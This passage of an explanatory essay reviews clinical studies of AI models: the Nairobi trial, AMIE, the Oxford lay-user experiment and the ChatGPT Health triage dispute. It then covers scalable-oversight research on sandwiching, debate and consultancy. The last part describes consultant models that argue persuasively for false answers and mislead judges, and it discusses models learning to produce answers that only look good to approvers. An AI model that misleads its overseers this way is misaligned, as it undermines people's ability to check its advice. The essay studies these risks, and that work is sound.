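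Finally, the raters may have rewarded things that do not affect recovery. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may partly have been grading GPT-4o's prose. The more specific measures of care support this suspicion. AI Consult made no clear difference to antibiotic decisions for patients with high fevers, to the use of malaria drugs, or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, though, and only 59 patients in the whole trial received a malaria drug. One sign of a real change in treatment was that spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, after adjustment. That saving is more than the model cost, but officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics instead of prescribing them less often.

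These explanations can all be partly true, and the trial can't separate them. A larger trial would record more failures, and longer follow-up would catch some of the harms that appear later. Neither would help if officers ignored good advice. To test that explanation, researchers could randomly assign some clinics to the kind of coaching Penda used in the first study.

The comparison group may have benefited from the tool too, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. Some officers in that group may have used it during the first study, and they worked in the same clinics as colleagues who still had it. In a survey during that study, one clinician reported that the improvement in notes had spread to colleagues without AI. Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly, so the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards.

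### A clinician with a model against a clinician without one

Neither Nairobi study measured how well GPT-4o would have treated the patients by itself. Suppose an officer makes 30 mistakes in 100 visits and the model correctly flags 25 of them. If the officer acts on one flag in five, the officer corrects only five mistakes, and a trial would measure just that benefit. Conversely, a model that would treat patients less well than the officer could still improve care if it flags mistakes the officer misses and the officer can tell which alerts to ignore.

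The trial was therefore a weak test of whether AI can outperform clinicians, and its inconclusive result is only weak evidence that AI can't. The clinicians were also not physicians, so we can infer little from the results about how the tool would affect doctors, who have longer training.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and Penda chose it partly because it answered quickly. A current model would probably give better advice, but researchers would still need a very large trial to detect a modest effect on such a rare outcome.

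### AMIE interviews patients in Boston

Google's medical system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) talks to patients directly. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital that supplied the emergency cases for the o1 study. *The Lancet* has since published the research (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

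AMIE ran on Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro, without extra medical training. Halfway through the study, the researchers switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. Detailed instructions guided the model through each stage of an interview. It asked about the patient's symptoms, updated a list of possible diagnoses, chose questions to distinguish between them, and checked its summary with the patient. It then described the possible diagnoses as topics to discuss with the doctor.

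One hundred patients completed a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched each conversation live on a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm, if the AI had seriously distressed the patient, or if the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the physician could correct any mistakes. The patient's own doctor received the transcript before the appointment.

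The supervisors stopped none of the conversations, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. They stepped in with remarks three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it treated a past operation as still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, puts the number of conversations that supervisors corrected or added to at up to six.

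The patients were at relatively low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. The study also excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Patients needed a computer, and over half were under 50, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits. Real patients were still less predictable than actors with a script. Two told AMIE about a different concern from the one on their chart, and had to leave the study because the new concern involved pregnancy or mental health.

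### Ninety percent, and the doctors' advantage

For each of the 98 patients who had seen their doctor, three internists read the medical records eight weeks after the appointment and decided on a final diagnosis. They did not know what AMIE had suggested. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 patients (90%). The diagnosis was in the top three for 73 patients (75%) and first for 55 (56%).

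For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. Many had minor illnesses that went away, and the internists had to rely on the judgment of a doctor who may have read AMIE's list first. Among doctors who read the transcript and answered a survey, 57% of cases were ones where they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. If a doctor accepted AMIE's suggestion and the patient got better without a test, AMIE would be scored as right even if the illness had been something else. AMIE also scored well on the 46 diagnoses that a test had confirmed, so this problem probably doesn't explain most of its accuracy.

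The researchers did not score the doctors against the final diagnoses in the same way. Instead, internists compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors' without knowing which were whose. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

The doctors had AMIE's interview and could also examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the typed conversation. A doctor who can listen to a patient's chest may not need the scan that a chatbot would sensibly suggest. So the doctors' lead on cost and practicality may reflect their extra information more than better judgment, and it is fairly impressive that AMIE's diagnoses were rated similarly to theirs. But the similar ratings do not establish that AMIE was as good as the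 doctors, because a study of 98 cases could easily miss a moderate difference.

The raters may also have recognised some of AMIE's work. The researchers tried to disguise it by shortening the longer list of diagnoses in each case and using an AI to put all the plans in the same format. They report that raters correctly identified the source in 59% of all cases. Raters made a guess in 84% of cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right.

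With real patients, AMIE did less well against doctors than it had in simulations. Google reported in June 2026 that AMIE had matched 21 primary care doctors at managing diseases in a study with actors, and that its plans were more precise and closer to guidelines than the doctors' plans. Doctors in such studies had to communicate by text, as chatbots normally do, whereas the Boston study let them work in their usual way.

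The Boston study can't show whether AMIE improved the patients' health, because every patient used it. According to Live Well News, doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits. That is a reason to run a trial with a comparison group to test whether AMIE improves care.

### Google's nationwide trial

Google is now running a randomized study with Included Health, an American company that provides medical care online, to compare the use of conversational AI with standard practice. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced the study in February, when it still needed ethics approval. The plan was to recruit consenting patients across the United States. By June, Google said the study had launched, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

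Schaekermann and Chen do not give the number of patients or the main outcome in their announcement, and what the trial can show depends on both. If most patients have minor complaints that clear up within two weeks, as in Nairobi, even several thousand may be too few to detect a modest effect on recovery. A change in how quickly patients get care would be easier to detect, but it would not show whether they were healthier as a result.

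## What happens when patients consult the model themselves

In the Boston study, a physician watched every conversation with AMIE, and the patient's own doctor received the transcript. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home usually have neither safeguard. They have to decide what to tell the model, whether to believe the answer and what to do about it, and the model's medical knowledge helps them only if they make all three decisions well.

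### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary people use LLMs for medical advice. In autumn 2024 the team, based mainly at Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine being the patient in a written scenario, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

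The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups could talk to a language model for as long as they liked. One had GPT-4o, one had Llama 3, and one had Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers.

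Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four others listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and a participant who named any condition on the combined list was counted as right. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
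|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of its answers named one.

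Part of that lead may come from the scoring. Someone who looks up symptoms on a website sees the names of diseases and can copy one down. A chatbot may just tell its user to go to hospital, and a user who followed that good advice but named no disease got no credit for the second question. The level of care matters more to a patient, and the models made no detectable difference to how well people chose it. With 600 answers per group, the study would probably have detected a benefit of eight percentage points, but it could have missed one of three or four. People in all four groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

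### Information lost in both directions

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. Some of this drop occurred because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which gave the model little basis for suggesting anything else.

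Doctors get missing information by interviewing patients, who can't be expected to know which details matter. AMIE did the same in Boston. The two studies are too different to compare directly, but AMIE's accuracy in Boston suggests that a system can recover much of the missing information if it leads the conversation.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a single unimportant term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in Britain.

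In the most alarming example, two people were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model responded inconsistently to similar messages. The one difference was that only the second person said the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important warning sign of such a bleed, but someone without medical training might easily leave it out. Even so, the symptoms both people described should have been enough to send either of them to hospital.

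Participants lost even more when they turned the models' replies into final answers. Like Goldman's novice, they could be given the right answer without recognising it. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in only about a third of final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgment added very little.

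When the researchers asked participants to explain their choices, one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, holding back a symptom and later checking it against the conditions the model had suggested. A wrong diagnosis will sometimes fail this test, and patients can try it without medical training. But it only works if the withheld symptom distinguishes between the possible diseases, and withholding an urgent symptom could be dangerous.

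Professionals can also fail to benefit from a model's advice. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone in both cases. The clinical officers in Nairobi often did not fully follow their model's alerts either. People without medical training have even less knowledge to help them decide which suggestions to accept.

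### Would a newer model or a cheaper test change the result?

The three Oxford models are now old. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reports that by June 2026 OpenAI's free default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, which the company says matches its best models on its own health evaluations. A current model would probably choose the right level of care more often than the 56% that the Oxford models averaged by themselves. But those models already named conditions correctly 95% of the time when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped. To help users name conditions correctly more often, a newer model would have to ask better questions or explain its answers more clearly. Many newer models may do both, but evaluations without human users can't measure how much this helps.

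Bean and colleagues looked for a test that was easier to run and would have predicted their results. They first gave the models 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually reached the 60% passing standard, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57%, considerably better than people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario did not predict how often people would. This is a reason for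 caution about MIRA's results, which also relied on an AI playing the patient, although a better simulation might behave more like real people.

The human participants weren't ill. They received £2.25 each to read about symptoms they didn't have. Someone in real pain might describe it in more detail and take more care over the answer, or might panic and do worse. The scenarios also covered mostly common illnesses, for which a public health website is hard to improve on. A chatbot might have a larger advantage with a rare disease that most people wouldn't know how to look up.

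Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, yet they were more likely to recommend language models for medical questions. Like MetaMed's clients, they could judge how helpful the service seemed but not whether its advice was right.

### Judging an answer by reading it

Perhaps people would judge medical advice better if they only had to read an answer rather than conduct the conversation. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with 150 questions posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions. The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated its answers, and from these ratings the researchers classed 56% of the answers as highly accurate and 44% as inaccurate.

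The researchers then took 30 doctors' answers, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written them:

| Type of answer | Readers who thought it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's answer | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Accurate AI answer | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
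| Inaccurate AI answer | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. In another experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

These figures show how little a lay overseer gains by reading an answer and accepting it if it seems valid. Suppose 56% of the AI's answers are accurate, as in the original set. If a reader accepts 95% of the accurate answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones, only 58% of the accepted answers will be accurate.

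Two weaknesses make the study's result less damning than it looks. An answer could count as inaccurate even if no physician had rejected it, because three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough. These physicians also appear to have known that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been no worse than the doctors' answers.

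The doctors' answers were also short and sometimes careless. One, about taping fingers, contains several typos, and readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI's. So the experiment doesn't show that people prefer an AI's bad advice to a doctor's carefully written advice, though it does show that clear writing can make doubtful advice look sound. Today's models write much more clearly than GPT-3 did, so although their mistakes are probably rarer, readers will find them at least as hard to notice. To catch them, a patient needs something besides the answer, such as the source it cites, an independent opinion or more structured help in judging the answer.

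### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it could tell how urgently patients needed care. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 30 scenarios, each written once with test results and examination findings and once without. They ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

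The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message. It had to give a short explanation, a percentage for its confidence and one of four letters, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had decided the correct letter from published guidelines. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. The results for the other half were:

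| Correct advice | Scenarios | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 2 | 48% | 52% | – |

The last row attracted most of the attention. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, meaning that it rated the need for care too low. But the 64 responses came from only two scenarios. In one, a patient with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. This scenario accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the other, the patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. All 33 errors were recommendations to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

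The 16 conditions made the sample look larger than it was. A referee pointed out in the study's published peer review that a model hasn't been given 960 separate tests if most of the variations barely affect its answers. A doctor's performance on one case also poorly predicts their performance on another (case specificity), which is a further reason not to estimate a general ability from two cases.

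After that referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health triaged them correctly in all 128 responses. Pooling all six emergencies would have lowered the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in real life, because the researchers chose the cases. The contrast between the original and added cases is more informative, because it suggests that the tool recognised obvious emergencies and had trouble with a patient who was still fairly well but getting worse.

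ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was little help in spotting its mistakes. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty.

The team also found a problem with the banner that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. They tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, and the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that it appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone had described how they might harm themselves. The later dispute over the letters matters less to this finding, which doesn't depend on where an answer falls on a scale of urgency.

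### The answers from OpenAI and the researchers

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it so far. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that the company also dismissed the Oxford study as a test of an older version.

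Before publication, a referee raised much the same objection to the format and suggested letting the model answer in its own words. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed letters made the scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that they had not tried any other wording. They also argued that the model was unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages real people send, because their vignettes gave it complete, well-organised information. The Oxford transcripts give this argument some support, but it assumes that the required format did not itself cause errors, which Ramaswamy and colleagues had not tested.

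### The reply's first study

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did test it in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. One of them was Enrico Coiera, who had earlier criticised Babylon's comparison of its software with doctors. The team could not use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested the general-purpose models that developers can access directly.

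In the first of two studies, five models assessed 17 new scenarios, both with exam rules like the original ones and as ordinary patient messages with no rules about the answer. They gave the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time with the rules and 70.1% without them.

The researchers then gave each model an asthma case 25 times requiring a letter as the answer and 25 times letting it answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times in its own words. Gemini 3 Flash went from six to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from zero to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In a smaller test, banning clarifying questions made little difference on its own, as one would expect when the model receives only one message and nobody would answer its questions.

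An early version of the paper presented these results as evidence that natural interaction "rescues" the models. Its title attributed poor performance to the format, "not model capability". But the researchers used their own scenarios, and their comparison of exam rules with ordinary messages changed several things at once.

### The second study and the retreat

For the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, gender and circumstances. They had an AI rewrite each one as a message a patient might send, keeping all the facts. A physician checked the rewrites and had eight replaced. Six models answered both the original and the rewritten vignettes, both with and without having to choose a letter. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free-text answers into letters, including some of their own.

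| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the natural format did worst, and requiring a letter choice in response to a patient-style message did best. The researchers withdrew their general claim that natural interaction restores performance and changed the title to "not only model capability".

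The answers behind the 50% were more cautious than the number suggests, so it confirms the original result less strongly than it appears to. The AI judges scored all the under-triaged free answers as C, which means "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". But a typical answer for the patient with ketoacidosis and no test results was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no letter for "today", and the judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. About 60% of all free answers to patient-style messages made the next step depend on something the model didn't know.

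A physician on the team reviewed a sample of the answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, and rated 20 of 23 as safe. For 15 disputed answers, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the original study's accepted range only six times. So some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement between doctors, especially about the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences.

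The reply doesn't show that the models' triage was sound. The models wrote a new answer in each format, so their advice may have changed along with the scoring. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 received the original prompts for the ketoacidosis patient without test results. It recommended emergency care in all eight versions without a remark playing down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight with such a remark. The second study left those remarks out. It also didn't test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't show how the product would have done with free answers. On the same 60 vignettes in their basic form, ChatGPT Health scored 80% in the published data, close to the six models' 81.8% under the same rules.

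*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a related study led by Fraile Navarro, examined three small models whose internal workings are open to researchers. According to the reply's summary, features related to medicine were active while the models read the case in either format, but inactive when they chose a letter. This fits the idea that the format affects how a model answers more than how it reads the case. Much larger commercial models may work differently.

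### The conversation neither side tested

OpenAI says ChatGPT Health would do better in a real conversation, but Ramaswamy and colleagues think that's unlikely. Neither the original test nor the reply allowed a second message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the model can ask questions and receive answers written in advance. That would show whether it asks the right questions, but the patient would still be perfectly cooperative.

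Advice to go to hospital if your ketones are high may be safe for a patient who understands it and owns a meter, but another patient may remember only the instruction to see a doctor. A physician who rates such advice as safe assumes that the patient will follow it correctly, which participants in the Oxford experiment often failed to do with simpler advice.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes the related objection that tests usually begin after somebody has turned the patient's worry into a well-formed medical problem. This is also true of a much larger triage test by Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. The chatbots received messages based on 112 psychiatric vignettes and under-triaged only 5.5% of emergencies. Almost all their errors overstated the urgency. But the messages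 contained every relevant fact and were typically more than 500 words long, and few people in a crisis would write messages like that.

A score from any of these tests therefore depends on the model, the format and the user. In the reply's second study, between 17% and 50% of responses from the same six models under-triaged the same four emergencies, depending on the wording and the answer format. In the Oxford study, the models named relevant conditions in about 95% of their own answers, but people who had used them did so in only about a third of theirs. A company that wants to claim its chatbot gives patients safe advice has to test it with people, in the form they will use.

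Ranji, commenting on the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies, thinks human clinicians are still better than chatbots at real-world triage. That may be true, but neither study can show it, because no clinicians triaged the same patients under the same conditions. A fair comparison would have some people phone a nurse and others consult a chatbot, then follow up to see how many in each group got the care they needed.

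Such a trial would be slow, and the products change quickly. By July 2026 OpenAI had announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, as CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports. Repeating the Oxford experiment would be a quicker first step. Paying its 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, so a company could afford to run it again for every new model.

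## Experiments in which non-experts oversee a more knowledgeable AI

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how people could get GPT-3 to give the best health advice it could. OpenAI had trained the model only to continue texts plausibly, so a question about symptoms might produce the kind of answer a random internet user would post. But the model could probably give better advice, because its training text covered far more medicine than most people ever read. Cotra also asked how people who knew less medicine than the model could tell when it had given its best advice.

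AI safety researchers study this second question because they expect AI systems will eventually know more than any expert, which would put everyone in the position of a patient without medical training. They call the general problem scalable oversight. In the earlier experiments, patients and readers had to judge an AI's advice without help, and did so badly. Oversight researchers test whether a better procedure can help people judge more accurately.

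### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed practising oversight on tasks where the model knows more than the non-experts and less than the experts, an arrangement she called sandwiching. The non-experts try to get expert-quality answers out of the model by any method they like, without help from the experts. When they think they have succeeded, the experts grade the result. People who know no French, for example, might try to get translations from a model that bilingual readers would accept.

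The experts are there to catch mistakes that nobody could catch in real use. If non-experts repeatedly succeeded on the first attempt, in many subjects, that would be some reason to trust their method where no expert could check it. Sandwiching tests the method of checking. It can't show that an AI outperforms doctors, because doctors would do the grading.

One reader of the proposal objected to any project that judged its success by human approval. If people reward a model for answers they approve of, it learns to produce answers that look good to them, which may not be good when people can't tell the difference. Something similar happened at MetaMed, where clients judged reports by their appearance and the company responded by improving the layout. The reader liked sandwiching because the experts' grades would expose this failure, provided nobody had used expert data earlier in the process.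 But the reader also thought there was an 80% chance that nobody would find a solution that worked across subjects without major new theoretical ideas.

Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem, so nobody knew how hard it was. The reader answered that very similar problems are much older than AI. A business owner who knows no law usually gets a worse contract than one who knows contract law, even if both have good lawyers. The comparison is fair, but it sets a high standard, because most business owners still get a better contract with a lawyer than without one. A patient might be satisfied with a similar improvement.

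### The first experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first sandwiching experiment at the AI company Anthropic. The paper uses medical advice from a model as an illustration, but the experiment tested two easier tasks. In one, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects. In the other, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which is too long to read in that time. Participants could chat with a model that Anthropic had trained as an assistant, which was much weaker than today's models, and could restart the conversation whenever they liked.

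| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about a long story |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model thus did better than either people or the model alone, though not as well as experts. In their notes, participants described several ways of checking a model that knew more than they did. Some asked it for individual facts and definitions before showing it the whole question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early. Some asked whether each of the four options was true, in a new conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. With the stories, they asked for a quotation containing the answer and then searched the text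 for it. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

These results are much better than those of the Oxford experiment, in which people with a chatbot identified medical conditions less often than people without one. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap. Bowman and colleagues' participants saw the full question and chose from only four answers, while the Oxford participants had to decide which symptoms to mention. Bowman and colleagues' participants also learned the right answer after each of 100 questions, so they could discover which ways of checking worked, which a patient with one illness has no chance to do.

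Only ten people took part, five for each task, and the researchers left out the best performer in each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, so they weren't non-experts in the relevant sense. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

The most worrying result is that participants became overconfident. On the exam questions, the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%. In 84 cases the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but it was right in only 81% of them. At that error rate, someone using this method to choose a treatment would be wrong about one time in five when almost certain. Participants sometimes believed plausible but false statements from the model because they had no independent way to check them.

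### How debate and consultancy work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more structured procedure in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems of equal ability argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do:

1. The researchers give each AI one of two answers, such as "this claim is true" and "this claim is false".
2. Both write an opening argument.
3. Each reads the other's argument and replies, usually for about three rounds. In some versions, the judge can ask questions.
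4. The judge chooses an answer.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge does not know which. The consultant represents an adviser equally willing to argue for true and false conclusions.

Debate depends on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Someone defending a false claim has to keep the story consistent under every challenge, while an opponent needs to find only one flaw. If this is right, an AI should usually have a better chance of winning a debate by telling the truth, and researchers could train honest models by rewarding them for winning.

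The assumption can fail if the judge can't follow the refutation. An AI might claim in one sentence that a patient's weak kidneys don't matter because the liver breaks down the drug, but refuting this may require explaining how the body handles the drug's by-products. A judge who understands only the claim may side with the liar. Goldman similarly worried that a novice could mistake a practised debater for the better-informed expert.

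Early debate experiments gave mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, link part of the variation to what the judge can see. In several studies, the debaters could read and quote from a story that the judge could not read. Debate did better than consultancy because the debaters brought out evidence that the judge lacked. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from giving judges evidence rather than helping them check an answer.

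Patients are often between these two conditions. They may be able to open a medical paper but not know which sentences matter. A debater who points to the right sentence could help them, as long as they can understand it.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to medicine. The researchers used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Experts had checked each claim against journal articles. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultants, and could cite sources. Each judge decided whether a claim was true, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then decided again. A session took about 11 minutes.

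| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most of this advantage came from judges with mainstream views, whom consultants often misled. Among sceptics, the difference could have been due to chance.

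When the judge started with the right answer and a lone consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge was still right at the end in only 49% of 140 sessions. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

But the comparison puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because few real advisers are wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it did not. If the consultant is right in a share *q* of cases and judges react in the same way, the judges' accuracy will be 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*). This is about 70% at *q* = 0.7, the same as after a debate, and about 79% at *q* = 0.9.

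A patient whose chatbot is right nine times out of ten would therefore do better to consult it than to judge debates in which an equally skilled advocate always argues for the wrong answer. Debate becomes more attractive when the patient doesn't know how reliable the adviser is, or already has two advisers who disagree.

The judges' confidence was also more realistic after a debate than after a consultancy. Their average squared error, a measure MetaMed could have used to score its forecasts, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after a debate, and worse after a consultancy.

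### Judges who begin with the wrong answer

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger study, which tested people on subjects that most of them knew little about. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things). Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, argued for both sides in short speeches, and 507 people judged the debates across five experiments. The researchers balanced each group so that about half its members started with a false general belief about the topic.

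Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, judges became more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The debate group started below that. If all its members had switched to tossing a coin, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that rise alone would be more than half of the improvement observed. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates. With a group that size, an observed 57.6% is compatible with a true rate of about 47% to 68%, so this result alone doesn't establish that debate made the judges better than chance.

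It also doesn't establish that debate works better than consultancy. One group improved and the other did not, but their final scores differed by only nine points, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small. Rahman and colleagues' direct comparison is stronger evidence on that point.

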